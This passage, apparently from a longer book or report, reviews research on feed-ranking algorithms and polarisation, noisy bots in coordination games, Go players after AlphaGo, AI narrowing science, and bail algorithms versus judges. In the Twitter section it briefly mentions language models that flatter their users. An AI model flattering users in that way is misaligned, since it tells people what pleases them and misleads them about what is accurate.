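Facebook's staff noticed and understood their problem much better than Knight Capital's did, and they had a remedy. One part of the algorithm ranked posts higher if they seemed likely to draw comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Early tests showed that weakening this part for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook did so in spring 2020. When the team proposed going further, Zuckerberg was unwilling to launch the change if it materially reduced the interaction measure, according to an internal memo. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding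 tests that gave less weight to likely comments and shares when ranking political posts. For more than a year, then, people at Facebook could have corrected the algorithm further but did not, because of a commercial goal.

Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before platforms like Facebook existed. His objection is reasonable, because the documents are good evidence of what staff and parties believed, but not of how the feed affected voters.

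### The experiments of the 2020 US election

Researchers can test how ranking affects users by changing it for some randomly chosen people and not for others. Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, ran the largest set of such trials on both platforms around the 2020 US election. In one of them, published in *Science* in July 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while others kept the normal ranking. The trial ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and had more than 20,000 participants on each platform.

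Participants with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than those with the normal feed. Those with the normal feed spent 73% more time on it than the average US user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023). Some of the time no longer spent on the platform went to TikTok and YouTube, as Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

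When feeds were in chronological order, uncivil posts, which had made up about 3% of what people saw on Facebook, fell by 43%. But posts from untrustworthy sources increased by 68.8% on Facebook, from 2.6% of the feed to roughly 4.4%, and by 22.1% on Instagram. Some critics had proposed chronological order as a remedy for the problems with ranking. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in political knowledge, in polarisation over issues or in affective polarisation, which is hostility towards people of the other party.

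Another trial in the project removed reshared posts, which Facebook's data scientists had blamed. Content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, but political news fell by more than half, because most of it reaches people through reshares. This crude fix for misinformation also removed accurate news, and participants ended up knowing less about the news. Polarisation did not change.

*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the same election that cut people's exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70%. The trial found no measurable effect on attitudes, even among those who had been seeing the most of this content. The average user had seen little of it before the trial.

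During the chronological-feed trial, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to its ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, which altered the normal feed they used for comparison. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, used a separate Meta dataset and found that untrustworthy news fell by around 24% as a share of news views after the election. They argue that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of the algorithm's apparent advantage over the chronological feed.

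The emergency changes probably don't explain the whole difference between the two feeds. Even if they caused the entire 24% drop and applied throughout the trial, untrustworthy sources would have made up about 3.4% of the normal Facebook feed without them, instead of 2.6%. That is still less than the 4.4% in the chronological feed. This is only a rough check, since the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the drop covers only part of the trial.

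The episode also shows that Meta could reduce misinformation by changing its ranking. It later withdrew the measures, and some employees have claimed it did so to promote growth.

### Hostile posts on Twitter and X

The trials on Meta's platforms measured changes in attitude over months, whereas Milli and colleagues studied the posts themselves and people's immediate reactions. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users of Twitter (now X). For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated both sets in mixed order.

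The posts the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. After reading them, people felt worse about those opponents, by 0.17. A standard deviation measures how much ratings vary; by a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Overall, participants rated the algorithm's picks only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and they rated its political picks 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm switched on. People's reactions are therefore an unreliable guide to what they would choose on reflection, a problem that also arises with language models that flatter their users. Users would also lose little that they say they value if a platform stopped ranking political posts by engagement.

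When Milli and colleagues re-sorted each person's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see, the feed became less angry and less partisan. But most of the hostile tweets that dropped out were aimed at the reader's own side, and attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so a platform with far more posts might do better.

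The bad feeling caused by reading a tweet may not last until the evening. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested for a longer-lasting effect in the summer of 2024. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds as they loaded. A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Participants saw their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group.

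Participants rated how warmly they felt towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Anger also changed by about 5 points in surveys inside the feed, but the emotional effects no longer showed up in the survey after the trial.

The change in warmth was small, about two points in 100. Piccardi and colleagues compare it to about three years of the long-term growth in partisan hostility in the United States, which makes it sound bigger than it is. The 95% confidence interval for the first group runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The final survey came the day after the trial, so it is unclear how long the change lasted.

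Still, the trial is encouraging. The extension deleted no posts, and Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that this was deliberate because of concerns about censorship. The extension also had no significant effect on how much time people spent or how often they liked and reshared posts, although a larger study might detect one. If that result holds up, a platform could use ranking to make its feed less hostile with little harm to its business.

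### Switching an algorithm on and off

While Piccardi and colleagues tested a type of content, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own algorithm in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, a study in *Nature*. X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About three-quarters of them had been using the ranked feed beforehand, so the researchers could study both people who switched it on and people who switched it off.

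Switching it on moved people's opinions to the right. Compared with those who stayed on the chronological feed, people who switched to the algorithm were:

- 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime
- 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable
- 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively

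The shift in opinion was 0.12 standard deviations across all the questions on policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these opinions. Affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party) and party loyalty did not change in either direction.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Posts from political activists made up 27% of the ranked feed and 22% of the chronological feed, while posts from news organisations made up 11% and 27%, respectively. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists it had shown them. A chronological feed consists of posts from followed accounts, so someone who later switches the algorithm off will keep seeing those activists. This could also explain why the 2020 trial, which switched off an algorithm its participants were already using, found no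 change in attitudes.

This explanation is plausible, but others are possible. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not adjust for personality. Only about 1,200 participants started on the chronological feed. The group used to test the other direction was three times as large and the estimates were close to zero, so a small sample does not explain the lack of an effect there.

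It is also unclear whether anyone at X intended the tilt. Posts in the ranked feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, so the tilt could be a by-product of ranking by engagement. It could also reflect the preferences of X's owner, Elon Musk, but an earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, long before he bought the company.

### Effects on individuals and on whole societies

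All these trials share a limitation that more participants would not remove. They change the feeds of a few people while the rest of the country carries on as before. Suppose that a person's hostility towards the other party has some base level. It rises by d if the person's own feed uses ranking, and by s if most people's feeds do, because politicians and publishers then write angrier posts to suit the algorithm. A trial compares people with and without ranking in the same country:

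(base + d + s) − (base + s) = d

The effect s cancels out because both groups have the same politicians. If d were half a point and s were 5 points, the trial would measure a difference of half a point, but ending ranking for everyone would eventually lower hostility by 5.5 points. The Polish party's move to 80% negative posts may be an example of s, since people with chronological feeds would see those posts too. Milli and colleagues raise the same concern about their own comparison, because people may have written many of the newest tweets with the algorithm in mind.

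s might be zero, or even negative if ranking also spreads useful news. To measure it, someone would have to vary the ranking between whole communities, much as the New York Stock Exchange's staggered automation varied trading conditions between stocks. Only a platform could do this, for example by introducing a new ranking country by country in random order.

The best-supported claim is that ranking by engagement can show people more hostile political posts than they would otherwise see, and more than they say they want. It may also have made whole countries more polarised. Some trials found an effect and others didn't, but none of them can settle whether it did.

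### What outsiders can oversee

Researchers who study feeds have found several ways past the secrecy that Rahwan and colleagues describe, each with a drawback.

One way to study these algorithms is to work with the company that runs them. In the 2020 project, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But Iyer reports that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, concluded that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers", though Wagner considered the studies rigorous. The academics could also see platform-wide data only in aggregated form.

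Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset that Meta had released to researchers but has not updated since 2022. They point out that platforms do not register changes to their algorithms in advance, as scientists do with experiments. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 emergency changes happened or what each one did. A company that knew it was being studied could adjust its ranking to look better.

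Researchers can use browser extensions without the platform's permission, and all three studies of Twitter and X used them. However, extensions depend on volunteers with desktop browsers. Piccardi and colleagues did not have access to all the posts on X, so they could add hostile posts only from other participants' feeds. Gauthier and colleagues could check which feed people were using only for those who ran their extension, and relied on self-reports for the rest. X could also have changed its algorithm during the study without telling them.

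Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give data to researchers whom a national regulator has vetted, if the research concerns systemic risks in the EU, such as risks to elections. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to request data that is not public, including the results of a platform's own A/B tests, in which the company tries out different versions on different users. Such results might have shown outsiders in 2018 some of what Facebook's staff were seeing. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Bagchi and colleagues caution that laws like this one help only if regulators enforce them properly. The Act gives researchers no right to change a feed themselves, so for new experiments they still need a browser extension or the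 company's cooperation.

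## Unplanned gains: bots in group games, Go players and scientists who use AI

Researchers can't change a whole country's feed as a platform can, but they can change the conditions for an entire small community. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) set up 230 online game networks of 20 members each and included three simple bots in most of them. Some of the bots helped people coordinate, especially when the bots occasionally acted at random. Benefits like this need to be checked as carefully as harms such as market crashes or angry feeds.

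### Bots that sometimes choose at random

Each player in the game picked green, orange or purple and could switch at any time. The group succeeded when no two connected players had the same colour. Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours. They had five minutes and could earn a bonus of up to $3, which shrank as time passed and disappeared if the group failed. Every network had at least six solutions.

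Of the 30 groups without bots, 20 solved the game, and half finished within 232 seconds. The other 10 got stuck. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours and both green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Ann will match somebody whatever colour she picks, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. If Ann's orange neighbour turns purple for no good reason, Ann can end the conflict with Ben by turning orange. The switch may create a new conflict elsewhere, but that one may be easy to fix.

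Every 1.5 seconds, each bot chose a colour. It picked at random with a probability of 0%, 10% or 30%, and otherwise chose the colour least common among its neighbours. Shirado and Christakis placed the bots in the positions with the most connections (central), in those with the fewest (peripheral) or anywhere. The table gives the number of groups, out of 20, that solved the game.

| Position of the bots | No noise | 10% noise | 30% noise |
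|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 12 | 17 | 10 |
| Random | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Peripheral | 10 | 13 | 14 |

With central bots at 10% noise, 85% of groups succeeded, compared with 67% of groups without bots. Half of the groups with these bots finished within 103 seconds. Fixing three players' colours in advance to match a known solution worked about as well, but that requires a map of the whole network, whereas the bots knew only their neighbours' colours.

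The bots also changed how people played with one another. People around central bots with no noise experimented less and stayed stuck for longer, while bots with 30% noise unsettled the whole network. Bots with 10% noise made well-connected people more willing to try a colour that looked wrong, and made people at the edges steadier. Stubborn conflicts then ended sooner, even between people with no bot as a neighbour. A trial that compared individuals within one network could have missed this benefit, for the same reason that the feed trials could miss society-wide harm.

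Only one of the nine set-ups, central bots with 10% noise, did significantly better than humans alone. In seven of the nine, a smaller share of groups succeeded than among humans alone. If the central bots with 10% noise had no effect, a difference in solution times as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time. A strict correction for making nine comparisons raises this to 13.5%, which is weak evidence. But the paper's supplementary information gives 0.5% after adjusting for some networks being harder than others, and the same correction raises that to 4.5%. The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it comes from only 20 games.

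In a further experiment, players knew which of their neighbours were bots. Solution times rose from about 103 to 153 seconds. That difference could be due to chance, but there were too few games to rule out a real slowdown.

Noise can also do harm in other games. *Occasional errors can benefit coordination* (Gächter, 2017) describes two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. In models where such players occasionally make mistakes, they end up hunting rabbits, because hunting the stag is risky when a partner may err. Even in the colouring game, simulations in *Random choices facilitate solutions to collective network coloring problems by artificial agents* (Jones, Pauls and Fu, 2021) show that the benefit of noise depends on how the randomness enters the agents' decisions and on the population.

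In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (2020), Shirado and Christakis later tried another approach, in a game where people decide how much to contribute to a common pot. Their bots intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% over the game, although it usually declines.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Shirado and Christakis built their bots to help people, whereas DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at the board game Go. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion. Its 37th move in the second game was a type that professionals considered bad, and the estimated chance of a professional playing it was about one in ten thousand. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were experimenting with such moves within months.

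To find out whether people played better afterwards, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human, estimated the chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen itself:

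Decision quality = 100% − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human's move)

If KataGo's move would win 54% of the time and the human's 51%, the human's move scores 97%.

Shin and colleagues measured each game's novelty by finding the first move that produced a sequence never seen in earlier games and subtracting that move's number from 60. A game that first departs from earlier games at move 10 scores 50, and one that departs at move 20 scores 40.

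The quality of Go players' decisions rose sharply after 2016. It had been nearly flat for the previous 66 years, which surprised the researchers. The novelty of their moves also rose sharply, after a slow decline that occurred because a growing archive of past games makes it harder to play something new early in a game.

The study's title credits novelty with the improvement, but the data support a weaker claim. Before 2016, novel moves scored 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves. Afterwards, other moves had improved by about 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, which cut the gap to 0.09 but still left novel moves no better than the rest on average. Each game also has only one novel move by this count, so most of the total gain came from other moves. Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

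### Did the players learn or memorise?

Players might simply have memorised the machine's moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

- They removed the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50, by which point 99% of games had left all known sequences. These had improved too.
- They examined replies to an opponent who had just departed from the machine's line, which no memorised sequence would cover, and again found improvement.
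- They counted only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and novelty still rose.
- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the archive, dated just before the breakthrough, so that copied moves would no longer count as new. The trend hardly changed.

A blog post, *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, argues that these tests are based on a misunderstanding of memorisation in Go. Chess players can memorise whole positions, but much of what Go players memorise is local, such as standard sequences in one corner. A player can therefore answer in a corner from memory even when the board as a whole is new. This objection weakens the first test less than the second and third, because the first removed moves that matched the machine's choice, and corner moves memorised from the machine would often match. Players probably memorised some moves and worked out others themselves,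 and the study can't show how much they did of each.

There is also no comparison group, since every professional could study the same programs. The timing is good evidence for an effect of AI, but other measures give a different starting date. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues measured how strongly the fights in different parts of the board depend on one another in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026). Professionals began to tolerate more of this dependence around 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, and the increase peaked in 2016–2019.

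A laboratory experiment provides firmer evidence that people can keep using what a machine discovers. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three trained programs joined the first generation of players in a game and introduced a counterintuitive strategy that only 1 in 600 people found alone. The strategy spread, and people were still using it after four further generations made up only of humans.

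Professional Go players study with a program but compete without it, so they have a reason to learn its ideas. Doctors who use a program while they work have less need to learn from it, and may lose skill.

### New for one person, familiar for the group

Youngblood and colleagues argue that researchers often confuse novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a work departs from earlier ones, while diversity is how much the works in a set differ from one another. If every professional Go player adopts the same surprising move, each game looks novel for a while, but the games become more alike.

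In Go, AI's effect on diversity seems less favourable than its effect on quality, but AI is not the only cause of the decline in variety. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analysed over 118,000 games from four centuries. According to Youngblood and colleagues' summary, AI caused only a modest, short-lived disruption. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s, then fallen as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. In chess, *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players who had received more AI feedback used a less varied set of openings as a group.

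### Scientists who use AI

The largest study of this tension, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), covered 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The team trained a language model that identified 310,957 of them as using AI, mostly older forms of machine learning.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders after 7.33 years on average, 1.37 years sooner than those who did not.

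Some of this advantage may come from who adopts AI. The career analysis counts anyone who has published at least one paper using AI as an AI scientist, and prolific people have more chances to do so. If one paper in a hundred used AI at random, 3% of scientists with three papers would qualify, compared with 26% of those with thirty. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and the advantage remained, though they concede they cannot fully establish cause.

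To measure breadth, they converted each paper into a point in a space of 768 dimensions, where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random, found the centre of the group and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

Knowledge extent = largest distance from the centre to any paper in the sample

They repeated this 1,000 times and did the same for papers that didn't use AI. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. A single outlying paper can determine this measure, but a second measure, based on how evenly papers spread over topics, also showed that research using AI was more concentrated.

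AI papers also led to less exchange among the researchers who built on them. Hao and colleagues looked at papers that cite the same earlier work and counted how many pairs of them were linked by a citation. The share was 22% lower when the earlier work used AI. Among ten such papers, which form 45 pairs, that would be like having 7 linked pairs instead of 9. They call the result "lonely crowds", in which many people gather around a popular topic but take little notice of each other. The crowding most likely happened because AI users chose topics with plentiful data. A topic's popularity and funding priority made almost no difference.

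### How everyone can gain while the group loses

Suppose ten scientists each work on a different question and each has a 10% chance of solving it. On average they solve one. AI then raises the chance to 30%, but only for questions with plenty of data, so all ten move to those. If n scientists divide themselves evenly among q questions and each succeeds independently with probability p, then:

Questions solved = q × (1 − (1 − p)^(n/q))

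| Situation | Successful projects | Different questions solved |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, ten questions | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| AI, ten data-rich questions | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI, five | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| AI, two | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| AI, one | 3.0 | 0.97 |

In every row with AI, each scientist is three times as likely to succeed and would be worse off giving it up alone. Yet when all ten work on one question, the group solves slightly less than it did without AI. If they split between even two questions, it solves more. The table leaves out the fact that repeated successes have some value as confirmation, and it counts all questions as equally important, although the neglected ones may matter more. Hao and colleagues worry particularly about the neglect of questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce.

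Their figure of 4.63% does not show which row science is in, because it compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers made up 0.75% of the total. Adding papers on a narrow range of topics does not narrow science as a whole unless they replace work on other topics.

In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) studied whole disciplines, using the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure how much the vocabulary of pairs of papers overlapped. Physics and mathematics stayed as varied as before. Computer science had been narrowing steadily since 2015, long before ChatGPT. Biomedical papers seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but most of the increase came from standard passages on licensing and authors' roles, and it largely disappeared when the researchers filtered out 105 stock phrases.

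The two studies are compatible, because research that uses AI can be narrower than other research without having narrowed science as a whole so far. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based research covers less varied topics and receives more citations, but it found more retractions too, so citations are a doubtful measure of the benefit to science.

### Do language models make ideas more alike?

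Experiments on brainstorming show the narrowing more directly. Youngblood and colleagues describe one in which people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Every idea from people without assistance was unique, but 94% of the ideas from people using ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

In another experiment, each person's list of ideas was about as varied with ChatGPT as with a different tool, but everyone's ideas combined were less varied. A user checking only their own list would therefore not notice the loss of variety. People's ideas overlap because many of them draw on the same model, which often repeats its most probable answers.

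These experiments pool the work of people who never see one another's ideas, but the results are better when people and models take turns building on earlier work. In one study, mixed groups outperformed both all-human and all-AI groups. In another, participants passed stories along a network. The all-AI groups began with the most varied stories, but the mixed groups' stories later became more varied. The AI agents kept little of the stories they received, while people preserved characters and plot.

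Newer models may also narrow ideas less. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found that research ideas from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, covered a clearly wider range than those from other models. The comparison with human ideas was inconclusive. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that widespread reliance on the same models could standardise how people reason. This is plausible, but evidence from brainstorming sessions can't establish an effect that large.

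### Prediction and oversight

Theory had already suggested that some randomness helps groups out of dead ends, so Shirado and Christakis tried it. Their main result was a gain they had aimed for. The surprise was how much randomness worked best and in which positions, which nobody could have predicted from the theory.

Close supervision would probably have prevented this gain. A bot that picks a clashing colour seems to be making a mistake, and players preferred the bots without noise, so an overseer would have seemed reasonable in correcting each such choice. But those corrections would have turned the bots with 10% noise into bots with none. Among groups with centrally placed bots, 17 succeeded when the bots had 10% noise and 12 when they had none.

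A professional might have rejected AlphaGo's 37th move if it had needed human approval. Players applied their own judgement later, when they studied the machine's moves at leisure and tried them in games, where a bad idea could at most lose them a game. It was reasonable to expect that people would improve, but not certain, since experts often stick with a familiar method when a better one exists.

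The crowding in science was perhaps the easiest effect to foresee, because AI needs data and so draws scientists to topics that already have them. Hao's team suspected something like this from the start. *Study says AI narrows research focus* (Zou, 2026) reports that they were puzzled that celebrated AI breakthroughs coincided with a decline in disruptive discoveries. Peer reviewers judge one paper at a time, so funders are better placed to notice the crowding. Funders could pay for new data on neglected questions, which would let scientists keep their individual gains and give them a reason to spread out.

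## Bail decisions: judges compared with an algorithm

A judge setting bail, unlike a Go player studying AlphaGo's moves, may have only a few minutes to decide and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Even so, economists have used bail decisions for the fullest attempt so far to measure the benefit lost by not using an algorithm.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. No court has convicted the defendant yet, so the decision should rest on a forecast of what they will do, not on what they deserve. New York City judges have to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) describes this task as very hard even for experienced judges. Judges in many other places also weigh the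 risk of a new crime. A defendant released by mistake may harm someone. According to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice*, people jailed unnecessarily can lose their jobs and become more likely to be convicted and to commit later crimes.

### The New York simulation

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm, using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released just under three-quarters of them, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model estimated each defendant's chance of missing a court date from the current charge, criminal record and age. The researchers tested it on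 cases not used in training.

In the simulation, the algorithm released defendants in order of risk, starting with the lowest, and stopped when it reached the judges' release rate. This reduced missed court dates, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. When the algorithm instead kept releasing people until missed court dates reached the same level as under the judges, it jailed up to 41.9% fewer people. Kleinberg and colleagues also found reductions in every category of crime, including violent crime.

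In round numbers, judges jailed 26 of every 100 defendants, and 11 of the 74 they released missed court. With the same number in jail, the algorithm would have reduced the number who missed court to about 8. Alternatively, it could have jailed only 15 people and kept that number at 11.

The judges made some large mistakes. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released then missed court.

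### Outcomes that nobody observes

If a judge jails a defendant, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. Outcomes are known only for the defendants whom judges released, and judges did not choose them at random. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because a "label" in machine learning is the outcome that a model learns to predict.

Suppose ten defendants have identical files. The judge notices that five of them have relatives in the courtroom, releases those five and jails the others. One of the five released defendants misses court, so a model trained on released defendants estimates a 20% risk for anyone with that file. If three of the jailed defendants would also have missed court, the true rate is 60% for the jailed group and 40% for all ten. The model still looks accurate when checked against court records, because they don't show what the jailed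 defendants would have done.

To get around this, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, two judges each handle 100 comparable defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 miss court.

To test the algorithm, the researchers would start with the 90 people whom the lenient judge released and let the algorithm jail the ten it rates riskiest. They know from the records which of the 90 missed court. If seven of the ten did, the 80 people still free would account for 11 missed court dates, three fewer than the strict judge had with the same number of people free.

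This comparison requires no guesses about unobserved outcomes, but it can only test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, not one that frees people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For their main figures, Kleinberg and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. The 41.9% figure is probably the less reliable of the two, because jailing fewer people means releasing some whom the judges had jailed.

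### Noise as a second source of loss

Judges also disagree with one another about similar defendants. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation of this kind noise, in a 2021 book of that name. They separate it from bias, which is an error that goes the same way on average:

Average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose a defendant has a 30% chance of missing court, and one judge estimates 20% while another estimates 40%. Their average is correct, so their average bias is zero, but each is off by 10 points and the average squared error is 100. These errors do not cancel out in court, because wrongly jailing one person does not correct the mistake of wrongly releasing another.

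Noise in how strict judges are leads to more missed court dates, even if every judge ranks defendants perfectly by risk. Suppose two judges see 100 defendants each. In both groups, the ten riskiest people each have a 50% chance of missing court, the next ten 40% and the next ten 30%. The lenient judge jails only the first ten, and the strict judge jails all thirty. If each jailed twenty instead, the total in jail would still be 40. On average, the lenient judge would prevent four missed dates by jailing ten more people, and the strict judge would add three by releasing ten, for a net reduction of one.

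An algorithm with a single cut-off would produce this gain even if it ranked people no better than the judges do. However, if it overrates the risk of some type of defendant, it will do so in every such case, whereas a defendant facing human judges may be assigned one who doesn't.

It's hard to say how much of the variation between real courts is noise. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy found that the share of cases in which defendants went free before trial without money bail ranged from 5% to 68% across Kentucky counties. Some of that gap presumably reflects differences in the cases.

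### Kentucky's reform

The New York figures come from a simulation in which the algorithm makes every decision. In real courts, judges see a score but make the decision themselves, and the results have been much less impressive. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed research from several disciplines and concluded that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

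Kentucky was an early adopter of risk assessment, which a 2011 law made a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson wrote that there was almost no evidence on what such tools do in practice, and studied more than a million Kentucky cases to provide some. Judges substantially changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and the judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Kentucky therefore got neither of the gains in the New York simulation, which were less crime at the same jailing rate or less jailing at the same crime rate.

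The law required judges to consider the score but left them free to ignore it. The form of the advice also matters. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive an explicit recommendation. Among marginal cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even when the predictions did not. The judges therefore cannot have been responding only to new information about risk.

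Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks for a decision. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, people can blame the judge, but nobody can point to a jailed defendant who would have behaved well. A judge who followed a recommendation to release can put some of the blame on the algorithm. Judges may therefore be protecting themselves in some of the cases where an algorithm could avoid jailing the defendant, and a better forecast alone would not change that.

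Results were better in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which adopted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in June 2014. A study of more than 60,000 cases by the research organisation MDRC found that the county used money bail less and released more defendants, with no increase in missed court dates or new crime, according to Arnold Ventures' *Pretrial reform in Mecklenburg County leads to increased pretrial release*. Arnold Ventures paid for the tool's development, so it has an interest in the result. The county also changed other policies and trained its judges at the same time, so the tool may account for only part of the results.

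### When judges overrule the algorithm

Judges might depart from a score because they know something it leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether they are right to do so, using 37,855 cases that 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city handled between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age at first arrest and earlier convictions, then rates the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6. It recommends jail for anyone with a 6 for new crimes, about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to jail and 12% of the recommendations to release.

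A lenient judge will see more misconduct (missed court dates or new arrests) than a strict one, even if both are equally good at forecasting. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate:

Effect of overrides = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

The result is zero for a judge who ranks defendants as the algorithm does but prefers to release more of them, and positive for a judge who ranks them worse than the algorithm does.

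The algorithm's rate depends partly on people whom judges jailed, so the selective labels problem applies here too. The researchers handled this by extrapolating across judges. Suppose judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of the defendants below a certain score see misconduct rates of 12%, 14% and 16% among those they release. If the trend continues, a judge who released all of them would see 18%, and so would an algorithm that released everyone below that score. This assumes a steady trend, but at most scores many of the city's judges already released a large share of defendants, so the researchers did not have to extrapolate far.

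Overrides raised misconduct among people released by an average of 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% of all judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random. By the value of review formula, most judges lost more through wrong overrides than they gained by catching the algorithm's errors.

The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. They resembled the other judges in age, political affiliation and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm did not use. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

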